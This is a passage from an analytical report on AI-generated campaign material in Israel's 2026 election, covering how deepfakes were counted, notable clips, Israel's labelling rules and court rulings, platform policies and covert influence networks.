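Counting the video makes sense if the aim is to record how often campaigns use AI tools. But a viewer who sees only the words "made with AI" could easily conclude that the man or his statements were fake, while one who recognises the interview might think the graphics were part of the original broadcast. A label for the whole video prevents neither mistake, because it doesn't show which part is AI.

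Ben-David told Calcalist that this was typical, and that campaigns made most of their AI content "as hybrid media rather than as fully AI-generated videos". Netanyahu's items also included an AI-generated picture marking six years since the Abraham Accords, the agreements that normalised Israel's relations with several Arab states, and an AI-edited photo of him with an interviewer, used to promote a podcast interview. The database marks a harmless edit, such as tidying up the background, the same way as a fabrication, such as showing two people shaking hands when they never met.

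### Were 15% of the posts deepfakes?

Kennedy was wrong to call the 15% "AI-generated deepfakes", because the project counted any use of AI, which makes the number much less alarming. NEWSru.co.il gave examples of AI use that the election rules don't treat as deepfakes, such as retouching a photo of a real event or adding an animation to genuine footage. Netanyahu's team did something similar with the Channel 14 interview. The site also stressed that being in the database did not in itself mean a post was false.

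The weekly columns give a rough limit on the number of deepfakes. On 19 October Einhorn reported a sharp jump in the previous week, with three peak days in a row on which the project identified 35 items a day as deepfakes. This must be a narrower category than AI content, since the project had found 138 AI items in a single day in August. If every day from 28 July to 18 October had matched those three, the total would have been about 2,900. The last eight days before the vote may well have been worse, and on the eve of the election Globes ran a headline saying that deepfakes were at their peak. But to reach 7,500, politicians would have had to publish more than 500 deepfakes a day in those eight days. The true number is probably well under half the number Kennedy's wording implies.

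Even the smaller number doesn't measure how many voters were deceived or how many posts were meant to deceive them, because a realistic scene with a clear notice on it can still be a deepfake. Kennedy's other two figures, for Likud and for Netanyahu, don't have this problem, because she described them simply as use of AI.

### Errors and gaps in the count

Detection software sometimes misses AI content and sometimes flags content made without it. Blizovsky warns that strange fingers, badly synchronised lips or a metallic voice don't prove that a video is AI, because ordinary editing, compression and poor recording can cause similar flaws. All three are common in campaign videos. Calcalist's description of the project doesn't include an error rate. As a hypothetical example, if the software wrongly flagged 2% of the roughly 7,500 August posts without AI, that would be 150 false alarms, about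 14% of the total of 1,097. The human reviewers were there to catch these.

The reviewers checked the items the software had flagged as AI, but apparently not those it had passed as genuine. If the software missed one AI post in five, the true share in August would have been about 16% instead of 12.7%. Generators were also improving during the campaign, and good fakes without a notice or watermark were the most likely to be missed. On balance, the count is more likely to be too low than too high. Neither missed AI items nor genuine items counted as AI could plausibly account for Likud's lead in August, when it had almost fourteen times as many AI items as the next party.

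AI-written text is a much bigger gap. The project examined written posts and audio as well as pictures, but in August all of the AI content it reported was videos and images. Chatbots very likely drafted captions or slogans for at least some of the 8,611 posts, since drafting text is probably the most common use of AI in any office. But nobody can reliably tell from a few sentences whether a person or a machine wrote them. If the project could have detected AI-written text, its figure might have been several times higher, though perhaps less interesting, since few voters would mind a politician's staff using ChatGPT to shorten a post.

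The count also covers only what politicians published under their own names. *Ben-Gvir's secret online army?* (Ettinger, 2026) reports that in September the watchdog FakeReporter identified more than 100 fake Instagram profiles that posed as Israelis and promoted the messages of Otzma Yehudit, Itamar Ben-Gvir's far-right party. Ettinger calls the profiles AI-generated, while Blizovsky says only that some of their pictures were. The party's official accounts had produced 30 AI items by mid-August. Whoever ran the fake profiles, their posts would not have appeared in the party's figures, and people who run anonymous accounts have far more reason than politicians to hide their use of AI.

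Projects that scan public posts also miss private messages. One researcher studied Elector, an app in which party activists entered information about their friends and relatives and tracked whether they had voted. The researcher wrote in The Seventh Eye that political activity was increasingly moving to personal channels like this, built on data about individual voters. A campaign could use AI to write a different private message for each person on such a list.

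## What did the campaigns use AI to show?

The campaigns mostly used AI to illustrate accusations they were already making. Likud showed the Jewish opposition leaders as servants of Arab politicians, and Yashar showed Netanyahu as a friend of Hamas. Many of the clips that caused arguments were too absurd for anyone to mistake for real footage, but both sides also made some that a hurried viewer could have believed.

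The material is easiest to sort by what viewers have to believe for it to work. Open fantasy and ridicule don't depend on anyone thinking the scene happened. Lifelike scenes of invented events work best on viewers who think the events might have happened. Flattering or decorative pictures rely on little more than viewers' goodwill, and AI-made songs and posters differ from ordinary campaign material mainly in being cheaper to make. Some clips fit more than one category. Several of the best-known clips came out before 28 July, when the Open University project started counting, so they are not among its roughly 7,500 AI posts.

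### Fantasy and ridicule

On 8 July Netanyahu posted a video in which an AI version of himself, in a doctor's coat and stethoscope, treated AI versions of prominent Israeli media critics for anxiety caused by watching "propaganda channels". He told them to turn the channels off and to take "Bibimol" every morning and "Bibicin" before bed. Al Bawaba's *Dr. Bibi?* (2026) reported that several viewers called it a blatant copy of a recent Trump video, in which Robert De Niro and Julia Roberts were among the patients. Even if viewers knew the scene was fake, the video could portray Netanyahu's critics as ill and let him avoid answering what they said.

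Eisenkot used the same technique in a video greeting for Netanyahu's 77th birthday on 21 October. In it, an AI-made Hamas member in a tunnel wondered what to wish "the person who has been protecting us for 20 years". An AI version of Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, then promised Netanyahu a bomb as a present after one more round of fighting without a victory. The Straits Times explained that the first joke referred to theories that Netanyahu had deliberately helped Hamas stay in power in Gaza, which he vehemently denies.

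The clip of Netanyahu and Trump laughing is harder to classify, because only half of it is fantasy. Netanyahu had posted it by 15 October, when the Russian site Life.ru reported on it in *Трамп и Нетаньяху смеются, Иран горит* (2026) ("Trump and Netanyahu laugh, Iran burns"). The two AI figures laugh for no stated reason before the clip cuts to real footage of bombing in Iran, set to thumping music. It ends with the message that Israel under Netanyahu will never surrender. In the accompanying text, Netanyahu wrote that he and Trump had saved Israel from the Iranian nuclear threat.

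Hardly anyone would mistake the laughing scene for a real meeting, and the bombing did happen. But the text's claim that the bombing had ended the danger is doubtful, and neither half of the video is evidence for it. Netanyahu himself may have privately doubted it. Life.ru, citing the American news site Axios, reported that the two leaders had recently discussed striking Iran again because he was worried by intelligence that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

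### A vote for them is a vote for Abbas

Likud began its main line of attack in the spring, after Bennett and Lapid announced in April that they would run together. One Likud image showed them as children sitting obediently in the back of a car with Mansour Abbas at the wheel. The caption said they would again go with "the Muslim Brotherhood, the terrorism supporters". In a video that Netanyahu captioned "taking off the masks", Bennett and Lapid embrace, smile and peel off their faces to reveal Abbas and Ahmad Tibi, another leading Arab politician. The video passed a million views within about a week, according to The Forward's *Netanyahu deploys AI videos as political weapon*. Another clip from Netanyahu's camp showed Arabs looming over what looked like a crumbling parliament building.

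By late June Eisenkot's party had overtaken Bennett and Lapid's in the polls, and he replaced them in Likud's AI videos. A July video showed him running past a young man to hug Abbas. In a later one, he walked through a crowd of supporters, cradling a baby with Abbas's face. The *Grand Theft Auto* parody, in which he steals votes for Arab politicians, was popular in October. Kennedy doesn't say who made it, and it may have come from a supporter rather than the party. Ifigenia Moutzi, the disinformation researcher who analysed posts for Kennedy, thought that turning politics into a game made it more accessible and easier to like and share.

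Abbas was an odd choice of villain. The Forward describes his party, Ra'am, as the most moderate Arab party, and he condemned Hamas more explicitly after 7 October than any other Arab political leader in Israel. He has also said that Israel was born as a Jewish state and will remain one. Ra'am emerged from a movement with ties to the Muslim Brotherhood, but Abbas denies any affiliation and has tried to distance the party from it. He also says that Netanyahu courted him as a coalition partner in 2021, which Netanyahu denies.

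Abbas was useful to Likud because of his part in the 2021 coalition. In a poll cited by The Forward, 72% of Jewish Israelis opposed including Arab parties in the government, as did 43% of centrist voters, whom Eisenkot and Bennett most needed to keep. Arik Rudnitzky, a researcher at the Israel Democracy Institute, told The Forward that the clips were "not about delegitimizing Arab voters" and that their target was Bennett. He is probably right about whose votes Likud wanted. But the clips could hurt Bennett only by using Abbas's face as an insult, which gave Arab voters good reason to feel insulted too.

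Other parties made the same accusation against Netanyahu. In February Avigdor Liberman, the leader of Yisrael Beytenu, posted an AI image of Netanyahu and Abbas holding hands in front of heart-shaped flowers, with the caption "Happy Valentine's Day". Netanyahu answered with a photograph of Liberman meeting Abbas, which he stressed was real and unedited. Liberman then shared ten posts showing Netanyahu with Arab leaders since the 1990s, including Yasser Arafat. By the end both men were using real pictures, and neither had said that meeting Abbas was acceptable.

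### The young man in the July video

The campaign's worst row over AI began on the evening of 20 July, when Netanyahu and Likud published a video in which Eisenkot runs with open arms towards a young man whose shirt says "Israeli unity", but swerves at the last moment and embraces Abbas. Many viewers thought the young man looked like Eisenkot's son Gal. Gal, a reservist, was killed by an explosion in a Gaza tunnel in December 2023, and Netanyahu attended his funeral.

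Einav Zangauker, whose son Matan spent 738 days as a hostage of Hamas, wrote that when she saw Eisenkot running she imagined Gal running to meet him. Limor Livnat, a former minister from Netanyahu's Likud party, called the video pathetic and wrote that Arthur Finkelstein, the American strategist who once advised Netanyahu, would never have approved it, as ynetnews reported in *Netanyahu AI video sparks outrage over figure resembling Eisenkot’s fallen son* (2026).

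Netanyahu's team denied any connection with Gal. The next day, Netanyahu and Likud released a second version that replaced the young man with a woman. Netanyahu accused online "extremists" of inventing conspiracy theories to hide a simple truth, that "Gadi Eisenkot has no government without the Arab parties and Yair Golan". His adviser Jonatan Urich shared the new version with the words "For the avoidance of doubt".

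A week later, on 29 July, a "senior diplomatic source" gave reporters travelling with Netanyahu in Washington a different explanation: the prime minister still hadn't seen the video and had only heard the reactions, according to Eichner (2026) in *הסרטון על איזנקוט? נתניהו לא ראה* ("The video about Eisenkot? Netanyahu hasn't seen it"). The source said it was best for everyone to leave bereavement alone, and complained that nobody cared about death threats against Netanyahu and his family. This explanation could be true, since aides often run politicians' accounts. If so, Netanyahu, or someone writing in his name, denounced the critics of a video Netanyahu hadn't watched.

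Nobody has shown that Likud meant the figure to be Gal. The video never identified him, and image generators often produce generic young men with short hair, so the denial is believable when it comes to the face. It is a weaker defense of the script, in which a man whose son died in the war runs to hug a young man and then rejects him. Even if nobody intended the connection to Gal, someone at Likud should have seen that viewers would make it. The young man also mattered little to the message, which stayed the same when a woman in the shirt replaced him.

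Walla, an Israeli news site, asked its readers whether Likud had crossed a line, and 75% chose the answer that it had really gone too far this time. Another 21% thought people were looking for reasons to criticise. Readers chose whether to answer, so the result doesn't measure public opinion. Eisenkot said in an October interview that the video had left him with "deep contempt" for Netanyahu and his entourage.

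Yashar's first reply contained no AI, according to i24NEWS's *Netanyahu accused of mocking Eisenkot's slain son in AI-generated campaign ad* (2026). The party compiled real clips of Likud politicians praising Abbas over the years. In one, Amichai Chikli, now a minister, said he was very impressed by Abbas's moderate line. The video ended with the claim that Netanyahu had no government without "the non-Zionist parties", probably meaning his ultra-Orthodox allies. It was an effective answer to the charge of hypocrisy, and it probably took longer to make than the video it answered.

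Urich was in trouble again on 29 July over an AI clip of Trump and Netanyahu joking in Hebrew at Eisenkot's expense. He deleted it within the day, after a letter from Yashar's lawyers. In the passages quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Gadi Eisenkot threatens legal action over AI video*, the lawyers accuse him of exploiting the prime minister's visit to Washington "to spread poison and venom". They don't accuse him of deceiving viewers, which would have been difficult because the clip showed Trump speaking Hebrew.

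### Realistic scenes that never happened

Yashar produced one of the clearest deepfakes of the campaign. On 15 October Eisenkot posted a video of Netanyahu chatting amiably on a video call with Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader who planned the 7 October attack and whom Israel killed in 2024. The Central Elections Committee ordered him to remove it. Eisenkot then posted a series of videos that all ended with Netanyahu covering his eyes and a message saying he had been warned and had done nothing, according to IsraelValley's extract from a report in the French newspaper Le Monde. The series referred to warnings that Netanyahu is alleged to have ignored shortly before the attack.

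An earlier Yashar video included a much milder invented scene, which showed Netanyahu shaking hands with Yitzhak Goldknopf and Moshe Gafni, two leaders of United Torah Judaism, for about three seconds. Likud's lawyer, Ilan Bombach, wrote to Eisenkot on 24 August that the men had never posed for such a picture and that someone had digitally altered their faces. He demanded that Eisenkot remove the video by noon the next day, according to the ultra-Orthodox news site Kikar HaShabbat in *הליכוד באולטימטום לאיזנקוט* (2026) ("Likud's ultimatum to Eisenkot"). The video carried a notice, but Bombach argued that it was not prominent enough.

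Each camp condemned realistic fakes when it was the target, but Likud had itself published a doctored photograph of Bennett celebrating with Arab leaders, which he called a "malicious forgery". In June Eisenkot petitioned against an AI video by Bezalel Smotrich, saying there was no place for "lying, deception, and manipulation", as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Gadi Eisenkot petitions for Bezalel Smotrich to remove AI-generated video*. Four months later, Eisenkot published the Sinwar call.

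Netanyahu's video of 22 October showed a lifelike, AI-generated Trump shopping in an Israeli market. A reporter stops him and asks how he would vote. Trump says that "Bibi" Netanyahu has his full support, then goes off to look for a krembo, a popular Israeli sweet. The Russian state broadcaster RT en Español described the video in *Netanyahu lanza video electoral con Trump 'cazando' postres* (2026). The market and the krembo mark it as a joke, but the endorsement is something Trump might well say. Someone who remembers the endorsement and forgets the market could believe that he really said it.

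Just before the vote, Netanyahu shared an AI image of a nuclear explosion over a city that news reports identified as Tel Aviv, with text warning of a "second Holocaust" if Israelis elected the wrong leader. Opposition leaders accused him of stoking fear and asked voters to judge him on his wartime record, according to IBTimes UK's *Netanyahu Posts AI Image of Tel Aviv Being Nuked* (2026). Nobody living in Israel could have mistaken the image for news, since Tel Aviv had not been destroyed. It illustrated a prediction, which was hard to check under the election rules, and made a remote possibility easy to imagine.

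Some of the fake Instagram profiles that promoted Otzma Yehudit's messages used AI-made pictures of their supposed owners. These portraits are meant to convince other users that ordinary Israelis hold the opinions posted beside them. They make no claim about a politician and are far less likely to lead to a legal threat than a fake of Netanyahu.

### Decoration, songs and other cheap material

The least controversial uses were probably also among the most common. They included Netanyahu's picture for the anniversary of the Abraham Accords and the edited photograph that advertised his podcast interview. Neither misled voters about anything that mattered. Journalists mostly covered the uses that caused arguments, so their reports give a poor idea of how parties such as the Democrats used AI from day to day, even though the Democrats had published more AI items by mid-August than any party except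 Likud.

The best example of cheap production is a video in which Netanyahu appears to rap in Spanish, made by an Israeli creator with no connection to Likud. The creator used AI to put Netanyahu into a video of a Dominican rapper, Bulin 47, performing outside a restaurant in Madrid. The original got almost 90 million views on the rapper's own page, and other people also used AI tools to swap faces into it. The Netanyahu version had almost 3 million views on the creator's Instagram page alone, according to the Israeli site Mako's *מיליונים צפו* (2026) ("Millions watched").

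Netanyahu shared the AI-generated rap clip on Instagram. On 10 October a page associated with Likud posted a video of him watching it and pretending to consider whether the performance was real, before admitting, "Well, it's AI". He then attacked his opponents. Yonatan Shalev, a young candidate for Bennett and Lapid's party, soon posted his own version of the rap. Within about a week, both sides had used a stranger's joke in their campaigns without having to pay for a song, a location or a performer.

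In a June feature for ynet, *רשתות חברתיות? בינה מלאכותית?* ("Social networks? Artificial intelligence?"), Zadok (2026) described a new generation of campaign consultants who believed that a party could reach millions of people on social media for the price of one billboard on Tel Aviv's main motorway, and that anyone who didn't use AI would be left behind. That month Eisenkot asked Netanyahu to stop publishing "incitement videos", and Urich replied that there were 400 more to come. The ultra-Orthodox site Haredim10, in *אהההה…* (2026) ("Uhhh..."), doesn't describe those videos as AI-made, although a campaign that wants 400 attack videos has an obvious reason to use AI, which can make one in an afternoon.

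### Do obvious fakes deceive nobody?

Defenders of the fantasy clips usually say they are satire and that no sensible person believes them. The Jerusalem Post made this case in a July editorial that was otherwise harsh about AI. It argued that Israelis have always mocked their leaders with impersonation and exaggeration, and that the rules should not outlaw jokes or protect politicians from embarrassment. It said the rules should prohibit deception, such as a fabricated recording of something a candidate never said, but allow absurd caricature.

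This works well for the question of whether the scene took place, since no one mistakes the image of Eisenkot and a baby with Abbas's face for a real event. But voters can also be wrong about who is allied with whom, and a picture can mislead them about that without looking real. The baby, the car and the masks all depict a relationship between Jewish and Arab politicians, which viewers can accept as true even if they laugh at the picture.

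Like the "The Right or Palestine" billboards, these pictures combined a forecast about coalitions with a much stronger claim, in this case that Arab politicians would control Eisenkot or that he was secretly one of them. When someone objected to the stronger claim, Likud could defend the forecast instead. Netanyahu did this in July, when he answered complaints about the hug with a sentence about coalition arithmetic.

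The forecast was largely right about Eisenkot but wrong about Bennett, who still opposed relying on Arab lawmakers in December. The stronger claim, that Bennett was a front for Abbas, had no support at any point. In the spring Bennett had said that the Arab parties were not Zionist "and therefore we will not rely on them".

A realistic fake can mislead voters less than an obvious one. The handshake between Netanyahu and ultra-Orthodox leaders in Yashar's August video may never have happened, but they were political allies, so a voter who believed the picture would not have been misled about the choice on the ballot. No one would have mistaken the masks for a real scene, but they gave a false impression of whom Bennett and Lapid represented.

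Newspaper cartoonists drew politicians as puppets long before computers, and a regulator that ruled on whether such a metaphor was fair would be ruling on politics. That is a good reason to leave the AI clips online, but they can still do harm. A newspaper cartoon looks like a drawing, whereas the clips have moving, recognisable faces. Rudnitzky thought AI gave the attacks more force because the result "looks real" and "hits a nerve". The Central Elections Committee told Kennedy that fakes could leave a lasting impression even with labels. Both were giving informed opinions, without measurements to support them.

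Eisenkot's October videos show that a ban on realistic fakes does little to stop the accusation behind them. Six days after the Committee made him remove the call with Sinwar, he again suggested that Netanyahu had protected Hamas, this time using a cartoonish militant in a tunnel. The Walla column *המסר מותר, הפיקסל אסור* ("The message is allowed, the pixel is forbidden", 2026) had described this problem in August, when the Committee was considering whether a cannon in the background of a video was a forbidden use of army property.

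## What did the rules require, and did they work?

Israel's rules got several misleading items removed in 2026, but often only weeks after they appeared. In December 2025, Israel still had no law requiring labels on AI content, according to Jewish Insider. Until the Knesset passed one in July, Justice Noam Sohlberg, chairman of the Central Elections Committee, had to rely on a 1959 law.

### The 1959 law and the image of Bennett and Lapid

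The Elections (Propaganda Methods) Law of 1959 governs how parties may campaign. Section 13 bans campaigning for one party in a way that amounts to "unfair interference" with another party's campaign. It doesn't mention any technology, so a judge can apply it to a forged leaflet or video.

In January 2026, Likud's official accounts posted an image of Bennett and Lapid with the leaders of the Arab parties. It spread to WhatsApp and Telegram groups within minutes, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Fabricated Bennett/Lapid Image and the New Age of Election Propaganda*. Bennett's party complained to the police and petitioned Sohlberg. He apparently dismissed the first petition, on 29 January, because the party hadn't warned Likud beforehand. He granted a second on 12 February.

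Bennett's side called the image an AI fake but offered no expert opinion or other evidence. The law firm S. Horowitz's *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law* explains that Sohlberg decided he didn't need any. The image broke Section 13 whether Likud had made it with AI or ordinary editing software, partly because it looked authentic. He added that clearly marking the image as unreal might well have kept it from being nearly certain to deceive voters.

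This was a sensible way to apply the old law, because voters who believe a forged photograph are equally misled whichever program produced it. It also saved the Committee from proving that something was AI-made, which is often impossible.

Israel National News reported that Sohlberg ordered Likud to remove the image from all its accounts and pay 8,500 shekels towards the other side's costs. But he refused to make Likud publish a correction. Bennett's party had waited a week before petitioning, and Sohlberg thought a correction would give the image renewed publicity. He may have been right, but without a correction, people who had seen the image in a WhatsApp group might never learn that it was fake.

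He also declined to order labels on all AI-made or edited campaign material, saying the Knesset should have the chance to regulate this first. The Israel Democracy Institute had wanted him to use Section 13 to ban any AI-generated depiction of a political rival. That would have banned the baby with Mansour Abbas's face as well as realistic forgeries.

### What campaigns had to label

The Institute had doubted that the Knesset could pass a labelling law before the election, but the Knesset passed one in July. The Central Elections Committee had initiated the law, which also set up polling stations for people displaced by the war. The labelling duty expires a year after election day, according to Israel National News.

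The Committee published the detailed rules on 26 July. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications*, list the main requirements:

- The disclosure notice can be a written statement or one of two standard symbols. One symbol is for material that someone created entirely or mostly by digital means, and the other is for material that someone altered significantly.
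- A notice must be prominent and legible, contrast strongly with a plain background, and use the same language as the material.
- On printed material and still images, the lettering must be at least 5% of the height of the content or 10 points, whichever is larger.
- In a video, the notice must stay on screen the whole time, with lettering at least 5% of the screen's height or width, whichever is larger.
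- In audio without pictures, a speaker must read the notice clearly at the beginning and end, at about the same volume and speed as the rest.

The 5% rule makes the notice hard to hide. On a poster two metres high, the letters would have to be at least 10 centimetres tall.

If a campaign follows these instructions, the Committee presumes that it has met the duty to disclose. But the rules don't replace other legal requirements, so a correctly labelled video can still break Section 13.

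The rules allow campaigns to use a written notice that identifies which part of the material is artificial, but don't require it. The symbols can't identify the artificial part, so a label that uses only symbols may be unclear on videos that mix real and artificial material, such as Netanyahu's with the Channel 14 interview.

### Did every AI post need a label?

Like Kennedy, Israel National News reported that all AI-generated posts needed a label. On the day the requirement took effect, the site wrote that it applied to campaign material "created or edited using artificial intelligence".

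The June version of the bill applied only to material that met two conditions, which Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler and three colleagues examined in a legal opinion for the Knesset's constitution committee. First, someone must have created the material digitally or edited it in a way that significantly changed it. Second, the material must depict a person, place, event, document or object, in images or sound, and be able to pass for an original recording. The July rules kept this limit, according to The Jerusalem Post.

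In the bill, "digital means" covered software in general, including AI. Kennedy's description was too narrow because a convincing photomontage made in Photoshop also needed a notice. It was also too broad, because an AI cartoon of Eisenkot as a video-game thief didn't need one. A speech that ChatGPT wrote didn't need one either, since the duty covered only pictures and sound.

Shwartz Altshuler and her colleagues supported labelling but thought the bill was badly drafted. Its definition of digital means was so wide that it included ordinary word processors. The bill didn't say whose judgement decides whether something could pass for a recording, and they suggested that of a "reasonable person". It also put the duty to label on whoever published the material, which could catch an ordinary user who unknowingly shared a fake clip but miss the candidate who had ordered it. They wanted to limit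 the duty to candidates, parties, groups active in the election and anyone they paid.

They also wanted the duty to cover AI-written text, which would have made it both more complete and much harder to enforce.

### Why a label didn't save Smotrich's video

In June, Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich posted a video on Facebook in which a figure resembling Eisenkot shook hands with Palestinian President Mahmoud Abbas. Mansour Abbas then joined them. A caption disclosed that the scenes were AI-generated.

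Eisenkot's party petitioned the Committee around 26 June, going by the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Video Sparks Election Misinformation Dispute in Israel*. Sohlberg ordered Smotrich and his party to delete the video everywhere. Israel National News reports two reasons for the order. First, the video could persuade viewers that events and relationships that had never existed were real, which was unfair interference under Section 13. Second, the caption didn't fix this, because the way Facebook displays posts makes users unlikely to notice such a label consistently.

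This fits the February ruling, in which Sohlberg suggested that a clear and visible warning might prevent deception. Smotrich's caption was neither clear nor visible enough. The July rules dealt with part of this problem by requiring large lettering throughout a video. A notice inside the picture also stays with a forwarded video unless someone crops it out, while a caption beside a Facebook post can easily disappear.

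A large notice might not have been enough to make the video legal. Sohlberg also objected that the video gave a false impression of political ties between Eisenkot and Mansour Abbas, and viewers could get that impression even if they knew the video was artificial. If giving such an impression were enough on its own to break Section 13, Likud's clip of Bennett and Lapid peeling off their faces to reveal two Arab politicians would be illegal too.

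The first reason, about invented events, is much safer for a judge to rely on, because whether Eisenkot shook Mahmoud Abbas's hand is a question of fact. Whether he had political ties with Mansour Abbas depends on what counts as a tie, and the answer can change after an election. By November, Eisenkot was trying to form a government that could survive only if Arab members abstained. This doesn't make Smotrich's video true, but it shows why a judge should avoid deciding whether a prediction about coalitions is fair.

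### Eisenkot's artificial soldiers

A ruling against Eisenkot went further, because it didn't depend on deception. On 10 July he posted a video of himself walking and talking about his life in the army, in front of mostly AI-generated scenery. Soldiers patrolled what looked like a Lebanese village, stood at a ceremony and knocked on a family's door, apparently to report a death.

Likud argued that this broke Section 2A of the 1959 law, which bans using public assets, including intangible ones, in a campaign. Eisenkot replied that anyone can generate a soldier with AI, so he had gained no unfair advantage from access to the army.

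On 6 August, Sohlberg (2026) sided with Likud in *תב"כ 87/26* ("Election Campaign Case 87/26"). He compared the AI soldiers to actors in uniform, whom anyone can also hire. In both cases the campaign uses the army's reputation, which belongs to the public. Equal access to AI addressed only fairness between candidates, one of the law's three purposes. The other two are to keep public assets for public use and to protect trust in the army's political neutrality.

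He considered the soldiers' repeated and prominent appearances a clear violation, but left open whether a brief, marginal appearance would also be one. He admitted that the case troubled him, because Israelis argue about the army in every election and a ban on images could restrict that argument. He answered that the Knesset had chosen these limits and that Eisenkot could express the same message in other ways.

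The comparison with actors is persuasive, but the result is a little strange. Under these rules, a campaign could publish a realistic fake of an opponent with a proper notice and have a reasonable chance of keeping it online. But a notice wouldn't have helped Eisenkot's soldiers, even though they told no lie about anyone.

### What the platforms did

TikTok's rules were stricter than the state's. According to The Jerusalem Post, TikTok required labels on realistic AI content and promised to remove fakes that could mislead voters or impersonate politicians, even if they were labelled. It banned false information about how, when and where to vote, even if the user meant it as a joke. It also barred politicians and parties from buying advertising or paying influencers to promote them.

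TikTok looks for AI content using a technical standard that records a file's origin and later changes, which sometimes lets it automatically label videos made with other companies' tools. It also puts invisible watermarks in content from its own AI tools. For the election, it set up a team of specialists in disinformation, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour.

These were promises, and there are no figures on how many Israeli fakes TikTok removed. There is reason to doubt the promises, because studies that the Israel Democracy Institute cited in January found that platforms including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube had properly labelled fewer than a third of the AI-generated images and videos posted on them.

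TikTok was also the platform where Israeli politicians posted the least AI content in August. Strict rules may have deterred some campaigns, but politicians may also have preferred platforms with older users, who are more likely to vote.

It is much less clear what Meta, X and Telegram did. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has labelled some AI content since 2024, but Smotrich's video stayed on Facebook long enough to need a ruling. Much of what people share on Telegram and WhatsApp is in groups that outsiders can't see.

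### Did the campaigns comply?

At least some campaigns seem to have ignored the labelling duty at first. On 29 July, three days after the duty took effect, Netanyahu's adviser Jonatan Urich received a warning letter, which The Seventh Eye published online. The letter accused him of posting six unlabelled deepfakes on X since then and demanded that he label or remove them. This is only an accusation, but six such posts in three days would be hard to explain as an oversight.

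By late August the arguments were about details, such as whether the notice on Yashar's handshake video was prominent enough. A rule on the size of notices is useful because anyone with a screenshot can check whether it was followed.

Nobody seems to have published an overall compliance rate. The Open University project could probably calculate one from its checks for notices, but it would have to count only the items it classed as deepfakes, because cartoons and minor edits needed no notice.

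There is better evidence about delays:

| Material | Posted | Removal ordered | Time online before the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likud's image of Bennett and Lapid | January | 12 February | At least two weeks |
| Smotrich's video of Eisenkot | By about 26 June | Apparently by 29 July | Probably up to five weeks |
| Eisenkot's video with AI soldiers | 10 July | 6 August | 27 days |
| Eisenkot's fake call between Netanyahu and Sinwar | 15 October | By 21 October | Six days at most |

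The date of the Smotrich ruling is an estimate. The letter to Urich mentions an earlier decision on petitions by Eisenkot's party, which was probably the Smotrich ruling.

The Committee acted much faster in October, when a four-week delay would have made any order pointless. But four cases are too few to show a general improvement, and some of the earlier delay was the petitioners' fault. Likud waited 11 days before complaining about the soldiers, which was one reason Sohlberg didn't order a temporary removal while he considered the case.

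Private pressure was sometimes quicker. Urich and Likud withdrew or changed their July clips within a day. But a campaign that expects to benefit from the controversy has no reason to back down.

### Were the penalties too weak?

The losing sides paid little. Likud had to pay 8,500 shekels over the image of Bennett and Lapid, and Eisenkot had to pay 5,000 over the soldiers. Both sums were contributions to the winning side's legal expenses, not fines. The 1959 law allows up to six months in prison or a fine, but there are no reports of anyone receiving either penalty for an unlabelled deepfake before election day.

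Eitan Ginzburg, an opposition member of the Knesset who sat on the Central Elections Committee, had already proposed a private bill in the spring that would have tripled the maximum penalties. According to its explanatory notes, parties broke campaign rules repeatedly because they calculated that the benefit outweighed the likely penalties. The amounts in 2026 support that argument, since a party would struggle to buy four weeks of any other national advertising for 5,000 shekels.

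Tougher sentences probably wouldn't have changed much, since prosecutors are unlikely to seek prison for a party leader over a campaign video. The bill's change to removal orders was more useful. The chairman normally has to hear the other side before ordering a removal, but Ginzburg wanted to let him remove an unlabelled fake immediately if waiting could cause serious and irreversible harm, and then hear the publisher within 24 hours.

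A mistaken order could block a true and important video on the last day of a campaign. That is a strong reason to limit such orders to invented events, such as a candidate appearing to withdraw, and not use them in disputes about satire or alliances. With that limit, the power seems worth having, because none of the three slower Israeli rulings would have come in time to stop something like Slovakia's fake recording.

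### Can labels work if voters ignore them?

Sohlberg said that Facebook users may not see a label. Research suggests that labels have limited effects even when people see them. Shwartz Altshuler and her colleagues acknowledged studies in which telling readers that a message came from AI didn't make it less persuasive.

The Institute's researchers answered that labels exist to inform voters, who remain free to be persuaded. They cited studies suggesting that people need the help. In one, participants who knew that some recordings were fake, and had heard examples, still identified only about 73% of the fakes. In another, people recognised AI-made images barely more often than by guessing. The researchers also compared the notice to an advertiser's name printed on a poster, which is useful even though someone can photograph the poster and crop the name out.

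This is a convincing case for requiring labels, but it also shows how limited they are. Voters can learn from a label that Netanyahu never had a friendly call with Sinwar, but it doesn't help them judge the video's claim that he deliberately kept Hamas in power.

The case for narrow rules depends on the same distinction. Parties that must label AI content can still say what they like, and if they are barred from showing invented events, they can still make the same accusation in another form. The drawback is that inflammatory attacks can continue. Three days before the vote, The Straits Times reported that both camps were still using AI to make them. Much of that material was legal, so its continued use is little evidence of whether parties obeyed the rules.

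Anonymous accounts were the biggest gap. Since 2022, Israeli law has required election adverts to name the person responsible for them, but only during the 90 days before the vote and on election day. The rule covers material from candidates, parties and anyone acting for them, as well as anything someone pays to publish. A party that secretly ran a network of fake profiles in October would therefore have been breaking the law, whether or not the profile pictures were AI-made.

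It is hard to prove who runs the accounts. The Institute's researchers suggested reversing the burden of proof. If a network was plainly inauthentic, for example because all its accounts were created at once, the Committee would presume that someone was paying for it unless its operators showed otherwise. That could help against an Israeli campaign once investigators had a suspect, but it would do little against a network run from abroad, whose operators have no reason to obey an Israeli judge.

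## What did foreign and anonymous networks do?

Throughout the campaign, people in Israel and abroad ran influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to shift public opinion while hiding who is behind them. They used fake accounts that posed as ordinary Israeli voters. Researchers blamed Iran for most of the foreign accounts, and FakeReporter linked one domestic network to a party's campaign. Several operations used AI to make faces and pictures, but it is mostly a guess whether AI also wrote their posts.

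### How a covert network works

The operators first need believable fake profiles. *Fake Israelis, real danger* (Feuer, 2026) describes "Rebecca Elia", an invented 34-year-old football fan who had supposedly gone to a Tel Aviv high school and who hated Netanyahu. Feuer, a journalist, had 45 Facebook friends in common with her, including other journalists, activists and academics. Many of them had probably accepted her because the others had, so the first few real friends are the hardest to get.

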